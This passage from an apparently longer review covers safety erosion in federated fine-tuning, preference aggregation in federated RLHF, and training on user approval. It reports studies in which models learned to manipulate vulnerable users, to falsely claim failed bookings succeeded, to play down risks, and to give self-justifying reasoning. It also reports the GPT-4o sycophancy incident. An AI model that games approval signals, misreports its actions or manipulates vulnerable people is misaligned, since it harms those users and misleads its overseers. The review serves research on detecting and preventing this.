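$G_f$ is the extra error on the task, $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the answers in the safety data, $\hat{\mu}$, differ from those in the task data, $\mu_f$. The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. A computer-security firm whose records contain answers to questions about malware would face a conflict with safety data that contains refusals to those questions. If no prompt occurs in both datasets, the limit is zero, and the model can learn the task perfectly without giving up any safety.

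Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't explain why fine-tuning on mathematics would weaken refusals, because harmful requests and school problems hardly overlap. The proof assumes that a model can learn the right answer to each prompt without disturbing its answers to others, which rules out forgetting. In their experiments, they used a general instruction dataset in place of safety data and measured prediction error on it instead of refusals. The results support the proof but provide little evidence about safety behaviour.

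### Do small losses add up over rounds?

Oh and Bui argue that a federation could lose its alignment through many declines that are each too small to notice. Suppose a shared model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and that rate falls by 0.3 percentage points with each round of training. After 50 rounds, it would refuse only 83%.

Now suppose the operator tests the model after every round with 1,000 new harmful prompts. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in the result, is

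$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{1000}} \approx 0.0044$$

or 0.44 points. A comparison between two rounds includes the random error of both tests, so its standard error is about 0.63 points, twice the loss that the operator hopes to detect. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the rate falls by more than two standard errors, the chance of an alarm in an early round is about 6%, compared with 2% when nothing is wrong. Making a loss of 0.3 points stand out by two standard errors would take about 17,000 prompts per round. Reusing the same prompts would remove some of the noise, because their difficulty would no longer vary between tests.

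Comparing each round with the starting model makes the drop much easier to detect. The drop is 1.5 points (about two standard errors) after five rounds and 3 points (nearly four standard errors) after ten.

The steady loss in this example is an assumption, and other patterns are plausible. Losses may stop once the clients' training has converged, or partly reverse, as they did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' later passes. They may also come suddenly. Peng and colleagues, whose work Bach and colleagues build on, found that an aligned model sits in a "safety basin", a sharp-edged region of possible weights. If a federated model drifts towards such an edge, its refusal rate could hold steady for 40 rounds and then collapse, and even a comparison with the starting model would give little warning.

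Averaging would mostly cancel the losses if the clients' data pushed the model in unrelated directions. Suppose each client's update is equally likely to raise or lower the refusal rate by about 3 percentage points, and these effects average as the weights do. With 100 clients, the combined update typically changes the rate by about 0.3 points, and the typical change after 50 rounds is about 2 points. But if the clients' updates also lower the rate by a mean of 0.3 points, averaging doesn't reduce that loss, and it adds up to an expected 15 points after 50 rounds.

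Fine-tuning seems likely to cause some loss of safety behaviour that is common across clients. Most clients' data will consist of requests followed by helpful answers, with hardly any refusals, so training on it pushes the model towards compliance. If models do tend to return to their state before safety training, that would add to the shared loss.

If safety fails abruptly once a model's weights move past some limit, averaging clients' models could either keep the shared model within that limit or carry it past. Suppose a model is safe as long as one particular weight stays between −1 and 1. The weight starts at 0, and client A moves it to 1.2 while client B moves it to −1.2. Both clients' own models are now unsafe, but the weights average to 0, so the shared model is safe. If both clients instead raise the weight by 0.6 in every round, the shared model is safe after one round and unsafe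 after two. In either case, averaging doesn't protect a client that keeps its own fine-tuned copy.

The closest test of compounding is Bach and colleagues' four-task sequence, which used one model and no federated averaging. Their main results are averaged over the four stages, so they do not show whether each stage further weakened safety. *Safe-FedLLM* does train a federation, but some of its clients are deliberate attackers. None of these works tests whether small safety losses compound when all clients mean well, so for now the claim that they do is supported only by argument.

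### What the remedies cost

Mixing safety data into training is the most effective remedy in these experiments. Alssum and colleagues tested several methods designed to stop networks from forgetting. DER replays stored safety examples and penalises the model if its outputs on them change. A-GEM uses the same kind of examples to remove any part of an update that would increase the error on them. LwF needs no safety data and keeps the model's internal response to the task data close to that of the aligned model. EWC penalises changes to the weights that were important for safety training.

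| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Mathematics problems solved | Attack success after code | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The mathematics score is 2.8 points lower with DER, although Alssum and colleagues describe the drop as less than 2 points. The test has 500 problems, so the random error in this difference is about as large as the difference itself, and the code test has even fewer problems.

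Excessive refusal may be the bigger drawback. In a harder version of the mathematics test, with some harmful examples in the training data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. In the same test, cutting the number of stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate against DER only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A federation's operator could therefore send clients a small set of the operator's own safety examples, or train the shared model on them between rounds, without seeing any private data. Alssum and colleagues tested neither arrangement.

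Sample selection needs no safety data. Bach and colleagues drop training examples with unusually high or low error, then train on the fifth of each batch whose gradient norms are closest to the median. Over the four-task sequence, this lowered the average attack success rate from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama 8B and from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. Average task scores stayed the same for Llama and rose by almost 2 points for Qwen2.5. Training on a random fifth of the data gave attack success rates of 31.9% for Llama and 31.1% for Qwen2.5, so the choice of examples accounted for about half of the benefit for Llama and most of it for Qwen2.5. The method needs 51% more computation, which would be a burden on phones, and both models still ended up much less safe than they started.

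Regularisation, which limits how far training can change the model, has had mixed results. A fixed KL penalty barely helped in Bach and colleagues' tests. For Llama 8B, the attack success rate was 43.6% with the penalty and 44.2% with plain fine-tuning, and for another model the penalty made it slightly higher. One likely reason is that the penalty only compares outputs on the task's own prompts, which give the model no reason to refuse.

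Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, strengthen the KL penalty whenever a separate detector judges a batch of training data to be risky. They argue that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from using fixed penalties and is not fundamental. The method works very well in their main tests, which use harmful training data. Those results may not carry over to ordinary clients, because the detector would flag little of their data and the penalty would stay near its minimum.

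Das and colleagues claim that penalising weight changes in the directions to which the model is most sensitive reduces drift by up to 50% without harming task performance. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) relies on a similar measure of sensitivity and did poorly on mathematics, so the claim needs independent testing.

SafeLoRA adjusts a trained adapter so that its changes stay closer to the direction in which safety training moved the weights. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that its effect on accuracy depends heavily on the settings. For Llama 8B trained on mathematics, the safest version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but reduced accuracy from 68% to 50%. Another version cut harmful answers to 3.2% and kept accuracy at 68%. For Qwen 8B trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate and less safe than the ordinary adapter.

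In federated training, how well safety is protected by keeping the model close to a reference depends on which reference the clients use. Chen and colleagues prove that if the weights stay within a distance $\rho$ of the aligned model, the error on safety data grows by at most $L\rho$, where $L$ measures how quickly that error can change near the aligned model. If every client stays within $\rho$ of the original aligned model, the mean of their weights does too, so the guarantee also covers the shared model. But if clients only stay within $\rho$ of the model they received at the start of the round, the shared model could be as far as $50\rho$ from the original after 50 rounds. Using the original model as the reference is safer but leaves less room to learn. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, staying close to the aligned weights limited progress on the new task more than mixing in alignment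 data did.

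## Whose preferences survive when a shared model is trained on many groups?

Whose preferences survive depends largely on how the server combines the groups' scores. If it takes the mean, a model can satisfy the groups better on average while serving one of them worse than before, as happened in half of the ranking experiments described below. Other rules protect the worst-served group better, though less reliably than their inventors suggest.

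Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In some federated versions, each client trains a local copy of the model. In the version covered here, the clients are whole groups of people, such as countries, and they only score answers:

1. The server's model answers a batch of questions, and the server sends the answers to every group.
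2. Each group scores every answer from 0 to 1, using a small reward model that predicts its members' preferences. The group's own data stay with it.
3. The server combines the scores for each answer into a single reward.
4. The server trains the model to make high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The updated model then answers the next batch.

Whose preferences survive depends on how the server combines the groups' scores in step 3. Suppose answer A scores 1 with four groups and 0 with a fifth, while answer C scores 0.6 with all five. If the server averages the scores, A gets a reward of 0.8 and C gets 0.6, so the model learns to give A, which the fifth group scores 0. If the server takes the minimum score instead, A gets 0 and C gets 0.6, so the model learns to give C, and the mean score falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

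A simple mean gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. Averaging therefore favours the preferences held by most groups, even if those groups contain a minority of the people.

### How APPA reweights the groups

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose a compromise that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. The server keeps a running record $h_g$ of each group's scores. After each round, the new record is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the group's latest average score. The group's weight is

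$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\left((1-h_g)/0.1\right)}{\sum_{g'} \exp\left((1-h_{g'})/0.1\right)}$$

and the reward for an answer that the $N$ groups score $r_1, \ldots, r_N$ is

$$R = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \exp(\alpha_g r_g)\right)$$

When the groups' scores are already almost equal, the server uses the plain mean instead.

If the model in the example has long been giving A, the first four groups have a record of 1 and the fifth has a record of 0. The fifth group then gets 99.98% of the weight. The reward is about 0.15 for C and almost zero for A, so training moves the model towards C. But once the model gives only C, all five records approach 0.6, the weights even out, and the reward is again higher for A. The two pressures balance when about a tenth of the answers are A. The fifth group then averages 0.54 and the mean over all groups is 0.62, which is close to the result of the minimum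 rule.

The weights react much less to small gaps. A group that trails another by 0.03 gets 1.35 times the other's weight, while a group that trails by 0.4 gets 55 times the other's weight. A group could gain weight by reporting scores lower than its true ones. The experiments below do not test for this, because every group uses the same frozen predictor.

In the design described, the server receives each group's scores. It doesn't need them individually, because the formulas use only sums over groups, and secure aggregation could compute those sums while each group kept its own record. The operator would then be unable to tell which group was behind the others.

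### What the experiments found

The same researchers tested an earlier version of the rule in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from Pew's international surveys, with each country as one client. In one task, the model predicted what share of people would choose each option, and in the other it ranked the options by popularity. They compared averaging, the minimum, the maximum and the adaptive rule.

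The rules differed little when the model predicted shares. With rewards based on Wasserstein distance, averaging, the minimum and the adaptive rule all gave an average distance of 0.05 and a distance of 0.06 for the worst-served country. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one set of shares into another. One reason for the similar results may be that the adaptive rule was rarely active. It switched to plain averaging whenever a fairness index reached 0.9, and the model's index was already 0.98 before this training began.

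The ranking results favour the adaptive rule less clearly than the paper's text suggests. They use a Borda score, which gives credit for each option in the right position and more credit for higher positions. The text reports a worst-group score of 0.61 for the adaptive rule with Borda rewards, but in the results table 0.61 is the average over groups. The worst group scored 0.45, compared with 0.47 under averaging.

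For APPA, Srewa and colleagues raised the switching threshold to 0.99 and tested three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 0.6B. They added OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions whose respondent groups include Protestants, Republicans, men and people from the South. They first trained each model to give the most common answer across groups, then trained it on the combined rewards. The table shows the Borda scores for ranking, with the mean over groups first and the worst group's score second.

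| Model and groups | Before RLHF | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama, countries | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen, countries | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Gemma, US groups | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
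| Llama, US groups | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Qwen, US groups | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Averaging raised the mean in all six rows of the table but lowered the worst-group score in three. The clearest case is Llama with countries as the groups, where the mean rose from 0.461 to 0.526 after RLHF but the lowest country score fell from 0.450 to 0.417. The higher mean hides this failure, although the drop is small and the table doesn't report variation between training runs.

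APPA's headline claim, an improvement of up to 28% for the worst group, comes from the first row, where the score is 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. Gemma's worst group scored 0.434 before any training, so APPA improved on the original model by only 6%. APPA beat averaging by 2% to 4% for the worst group when Gemma and Llama predicted shares.

APPA did not score highest in every test. With US groups, averaging had a higher mean for Gemma, while the minimum rule did better for the worst group with Llama and Qwen. When Qwen predicted shares for US groups, the minimum rule also had the higher mean, 0.823 against 0.780. The worst US groups scored poorly under every rule. On a question with four options, a random ranking would average 0.25.

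APPA beat the minimum rule for the worst-served country, even though the minimum rule is supposed to protect that country. This is probably because the server takes the minimum separately for each answer. The lowest score may come from Egypt on one question and Canada on the next, so the minimum rule does not concentrate on the country with the lowest overall score, whereas APPA does by using its running record.

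The fairness index is 1 when all groups give the same score, however low that score is, so it has the same weakness as the standard deviation across clients. When the three models predicted shares for countries, the index for averaging was exactly 0.0300 below the index for the minimum rule in each. This identical gap is unexplained and needs checking before anyone relies on it.

All of the scores also depend on a predictor called PluralLLM. Most countries answered only some of the Pew questions, so the researchers used PluralLLM's predictions as the groups' preferences, both to train the models and to grade them. If the predictor is wrong about a small group, a model can score well by matching the error. PluralLLM was itself trained with federated averaging, so it may well be less accurate for unusual groups.

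### Is a country a fair stand-in for its people's values?

A person's country helps predict how closely a language model's answers will match theirs, but it leaves out a lot. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten commercial language models with those of each of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, in 29 European countries and Israel. Country explained about as much of the variation in how closely the answers matched as 15 social and demographic variables together, including education, income and religion. Using both explained substantially more than using either alone.

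That result concerns how well existing models match people, not how much people's values differ. Wightman and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute about how much values differ within and between countries. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units.

When a whole country is one client, no aggregation rule can protect a minority inside it, because opposite errors can cancel in the country's total. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reversed the two figures would still get a perfect score if the server received only the total.

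Dividing people more finely brings other problems. Smaller groups have fewer respondents, so the estimates are noisier. The US groups in the APPA experiments also overlap, since a man from the South can also be Protestant and Republican, so the mean over these groups counts some people several times. Wu and Bodhwani note that overlapping groups cannot simply be added up to give a population.

Even an accurate survey may measure the wrong thing, because RLHF is supposed to capture which answers people want from the model, and these may differ from their own opinions. For example, one survey question in the experiments asks whether Germany has too much influence in the EU. Someone who thinks it does may still want an assistant to give both sides.

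It is also unclear whether training on questionnaires changes anything else a model writes, and Srewa and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns that a model may support a value when asked about it but still write texts that conflict with it. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested about a dozen models and found that a model's apparent cultural position was often indistinguishable from noise.

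### Should a model match its users' values at all?

Suppose the model produces an answer D that scores 0.9 with all five groups but contains a popular medical falsehood. D would beat A and C under averaging, the minimum rule and APPA. These rules settle disagreements between groups, so they don't protect against a flawed answer that every group likes.

Some researchers therefore want a fixed minimum set of norms that no group can override by voting. Others, who favour pluralistic alignment, want models to reflect the range of people's values. A model can do this by presenting the range of reasonable views, adopting a particular view on request, or reproducing the shares of a population that hold each view. APPA's share-prediction task is closest to the last, except that the model gives one answer for all groups and isn't told which group is asking.

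The best argument for pluralism is about legitimacy. If a developer doesn't consult the affected groups, the model's values will come from the developer's staff and the people hired to rate answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that such raters can over-represent some demographic groups. Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't solve this either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that averaging looks democratic but smooths over legitimate differences. Where values truly conflict, no expert can work out the correct compromise, so the people who must live with it have a strong claim to help choose it.

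Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for a floor. They would train models to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to local values on everything else, such as the balance between economic growth and conservation. Their strongest argument is that a model cannot stay neutral on some widely held values. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries a majority do. A model that matches local opinion in those countries would endorse hitting children. A developer that prevents this overrules the majority, and Kazeev and Phan think it should do so openly, under a stated rule.

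One objection is that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

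This is a good defence of accuracy, and it would exclude answer D, but it works less well for Kazeev and Phan's own examples. The claim that hitting children does no harm is factually wrong, but the claim that parents have a right to do it is a value judgement, and the practice is legal in over 130 jurisdictions. Lawfulness doesn't protect gay people in the 67 countries that criminalise same-sex activity. Kazeev and Phan say they do not mean obedience to every statute, and they keep separate safety limits on requests that are legal but harmful. The outcome in such cases would depend largely on those limits, and someone has to choose them.

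The two camps partly agree. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that prominent pluralist proposals already exclude hateful or unreasonable answers, and the floor they themselves propose would be public and open to challenge. The camps still disagree about whether a fair procedure can justify the limits. Pluralists can point to Collective Constitutional AI, which used public deliberation to choose a model's principles. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair procedure can still produce a bad norm, since majorities have often voted for discrimination.

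In federated RLHF, an operator could enforce a minimum standard between steps 1 and 2 by rejecting answers that fail a safety or accuracy check before any group scores them. The check would need no private data, because the server's own model writes the answers. Neither federated experiment includes such a check or measures whether the trained models still refuse harmful requests.

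## What does a model learn when users' approval is the training signal?

A model trained on users' approval learns to produce whatever they approve of. That is often a good answer, but it can also be flattery, a convenient lie or encouragement to do something harmful. In one experiment with simulated users, a model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% who would reward it for doing so, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

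Even a seemingly harmless approval signal can teach a model unwanted behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chat model to earn "love" reactions. People tend to leave that reaction as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training raised the share of the model's messages that contained "bye" from 0.72% to 2%, and more aggressive training raised it to 2.8%. In some conversations the model said "bye" at every turn. The paper suggests maximising the reaction only while a separate helpfulness score stays high, but leaves that to future work.

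### Targeted manipulation of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users approve of harmful answers. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. A second language model rated each conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth of conversations stood in for thumbs-up ratings and the bottom sixteenth for thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to produce more replies like those in the top group and fewer like those in the bottom group, and repeated the cycle.

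They wrote about 128,000 opening situations, using another language model, in four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Help with bookings | A successful booking, although the booking tool always failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
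| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the harmful choice | Play down the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

In these first runs every user rewarded harmful replies, which is implausible for people seeking therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of simulated user. Vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave higher ratings to replies that supported the harmful habit. The other users, whose profiles described them as independent, did not reward such support. The model received each profile at the start of the conversation, presented as notes from earlier sessions.

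The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in vulnerable users and to respond appropriately to the rest, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. In one example from a related run with 10% vulnerable users, Williams and colleagues gave the trained model two versions of a man, one of them gullible, who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was struggling to stay awake at work. The model told the gullible version to take a small dose, and offered to help the other find safer ways to cope with exhaustion.

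The way training examples were selected may help explain why so few users had such an effect. If the vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could make up almost a third of the top-rated sixteenth. A real system could have a similar imbalance if its most dependent users also left the most ratings.

A profile that calls a user gullible makes them easy to target, so Williams and colleagues tested subtler clues. The model still learned to tell vulnerable users from others when the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and when there was no profile and the only clues were in the user's message. When those clues were very subtle, it struggled in conversations with one reply but succeeded in those with two. When both groups started from identical situations, 75% of conversations with vulnerable users turned harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.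 But half of the users in these tests were vulnerable, so the results don't show that a model could find a vulnerable 2% from such subtle clues.

### Why ratings and benchmarks miss the harm

Suppose 98% of users rate every reply 8 out of 10. The other 2% rate sound advice 5 and replies that encourage their habit 9. If the model starts encouraging the habit, the average rating rises from 7.94 to 8.02.

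In the earlier examples of silent failure, an operator could find the loss by breaking the average down by group. Here, that breakdown would mislead the operator further, because the harmed users' rating rises from 5 to 9 and they appear to have gained the most. The operator needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on users' approval.

Standard benchmarks, which don't depend on users' approval, also failed to detect what the models had learned. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models one test for toxic language and two for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared.

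This is less surprising given that the benchmarks consist of quiz questions, requests for comments on poems and arguments, and unfinished sentences to complete. None of these resembles a gullible person asking whether to keep gambling. But the harmful behaviour also appeared outside the situations used in training. For example, a model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings.

Using a language model to judge the actual conversations worked better when the harm was obvious and was less reliable for subtle steering. The verdict could also depend on what information the judge had about the user. GPT-4o mini, the judge, classed encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only when it also had information showing that the user was gullible. An operator that removes personal details before a judge reads the conversations might therefore miss some of the harm.

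### Safety data and judges as remedies

Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into every training cycle, but harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely fell, even when such data made up 75% of the total. Alssum and colleagues, however, found that a few hundred safety examples could preserve refusals during fine-tuning on mathematics or code. The results probably differ because fine-tuning on mathematics doesn't reward harmful answers, whereas the simulated users rewarded them in every cycle.

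The safety data did improve the models' benchmark scores. An operator who relied on those scores would conclude that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried guiding its judgements with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

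In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge failed to filter out much of this, even though it had access to the failed tool calls. Williams and colleagues had also told it that users could not see these calls and that hiding an error was a form of deception.

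The judge did better in the therapy and political settings, where the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the model's average output. But training on these borderline conversations still taught the model more extreme behaviour. So even a filter that assesses each conversation correctly can fail to produce a safe model.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the model would correct itself if it wrote out its reasoning before replying. It almost never did. In its reasoning, the model usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even though its training had not included written reasoning. An operator who reads such reasoning may see an openly manipulative plan or a sincere-sounding excuse.

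### What simulated users can and cannot prove

These experiments show that training on users' approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and taking up a harmful habit doesn't reliably put people in a better mood when they rate a chatbot. The researchers did not test real users because it would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

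The argument holds only if at least a small share of real people reward harmful support, which is plausible. The model must also be able to recognise those people from their conversations, and their ratings must outweigh the rest of the training. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because ratings were the only reward in the main runs, whereas a company would normally combine them with rewards for accuracy and safety.

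Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback could make a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers were right. This supports the general mechanism but not the targeting, because a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it. Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback, though this doesn't establish that the training was responsible.

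Each of these experiments trained one model shared by all users. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate adapter, but they did not test this. Such an adapter wouldn't need to learn to identify vulnerable users, because all its feedback would come from one person. However, it would also have far less feedback to learn from.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

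The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI trained the model centrally and released it to everyone, so the case involves neither federated learning nor personal adapters. It is still relevant because a change in training made the model's behaviour worse while the company's usual measures looked good.

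OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

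Suppose, as an illustration, that the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and that each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. A developer who tests the changes separately would not see this reversal.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which ran it on fixed sets of prompts, generally had good results. So did its A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on aggregate measures such as thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the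 A/B test could not provide an independent check.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

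OpenAI noticed the model's flattery within days of release, probably because it was obvious and affected many people. If the model had flattered only a small group who liked it, fewer people would have complained and the average across users would not have changed much.

Memory's role is unclear. OpenAI wrote that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It published no comparison of the updated model with and without memory, or with and without the new reward. Its explanation is plausible, and it had data that outsiders lack, but it did not publish enough for anyone else to confirm the cause.

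OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. These changes address the right weakness, since testers' doubts could now stop a release. But OpenAI published the list a week after the update went live, too early to include evidence that they worked.

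### Agents that learn from live use

OpenAI gathered ratings, trained a new version and then released it. Some newer systems update an agent while people are using it, which leaves less time for review between versions. Three research systems from 2025 and 2026 use quite different signals:

| System | What training changes | Signal | Main measure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | The weights of a model that one or more users share | A judge model's reading of the user's reply or a tool's output | For personal agents, sessions needed to satisfy a user's preference |
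| CLaaS | An adapter | An automatic check that the agent kept to its rules | Share of conversations that pass the check |
| Fed-SE | Adapters that a server averages | Whether the task succeeded | Share of tasks completed |

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training on approval. It is built for agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A judge model scores each of the agent's actions as good, bad or neutral based on what happens next. If the user asks the same thing again, the action was probably bad. If the user explains what the agent should have done, the judge also turns the correction into a short hint. The system compares how likely each word of the agent's reply would have been with and without the hint, and trains the agent to favour the words the hint makes more likely.

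They tested it on school mathematics problems with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look as if an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent counted as adapted once its first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. This took an average of 10.3 sessions when all three users trained one shared model and 15.0 when each trained a separate one. Two systems that store information instead of retraining the model took about 15 sessions either way.

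These figures measure how fast the agent learned what each user wanted, not whether it should have. In the student's case, success meant helping to hide the use of AI. Marking counted as detailed if it ran to at least 100 tokens, and a comment counted as friendly if it contained phrases such as "well done!", so neither measure shows whether the marking was right. The comparison doesn't test fairness, safety, or what happens when users who share a model want incompatible things.

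Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model, and call for stronger filtering of the training data. But filtering out malicious users would not solve the problem that Williams and colleagues describe, because the vulnerable users in their study sincerely like the harmful replies. The problem in the booking example could also recur, because if an agent falsely reports success and the user thanks it, a judge that relies on the user's reply may score the lie as good.

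*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning from live use can strengthen rule-following if the training signal rewards it. In the experiment, a model with 8 billion weights was given a set of complex rules, and an attacking model tried to talk it into breaking them. An automatic checker scored each conversation, and the system trained the adapter on recent conversations several times over. Before training, the model kept to its rules in 27.2% of conversations. The best training method raised this to 75.2%, while adding examples to the prompt instead of training gave 24.1%.

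The 75.2% covers all 100 scenarios, including those the model had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet reached, it averaged 61.2%, still a large gain. Fallah and colleagues also measured forgetting, but only as lost performance on earlier scenarios of the same kind. These results don't show whether the model still refused harmful requests, treated groups equally or remained helpful to honest users. An agent that learns to resist manipulation could also become too suspicious of ordinary requests.

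*Fed-SE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the three that uses federated training. Each of its five clients has a different kind of task, such as online shopping, solving a maze or guessing a word. Each client's agent attempts its tasks and trains an adapter to imitate its successful attempts. The server takes the unweighted mean of the adapters. After 20 rounds, the average success rate was 66%, compared with 56% for ordinary federated averaging on fixed data.

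Fed-SE doesn't use users' approval as a training signal, so it doesn't directly reward flattery. But it filters attempts only by their outcome. If a shopping agent bought the right item by ignoring a spending limit that the success test didn't check, the client would save that attempt as a good example, and averaging would pass some of what the agent learned to the other clients.

Chen and colleagues' average success rate can obscure a large loss on a single task. When clients in one test trained only on the latest round's successes, the average fell from 66.1% to 64.1%, but success in the maze fell from 80% to 40%. That loss alone would have lowered an equally weighted average of the five tasks by 8 points. The published averages evidently give some tasks more weight than others, since the plain mean of Fed-SE's five scores is 61%, not 66%.

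Chen and colleagues report success rates but no measure of fairness or safety. Their base model, Llama 2 Chat, had already been trained for safety, so they could have tested whether it still refused harmful requests after each of the 20 rounds. That would have directly tested whether small safety losses add up in a federation of well-meaning clients.

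## Can memory change an agent's behaviour while its weights stay fixed?

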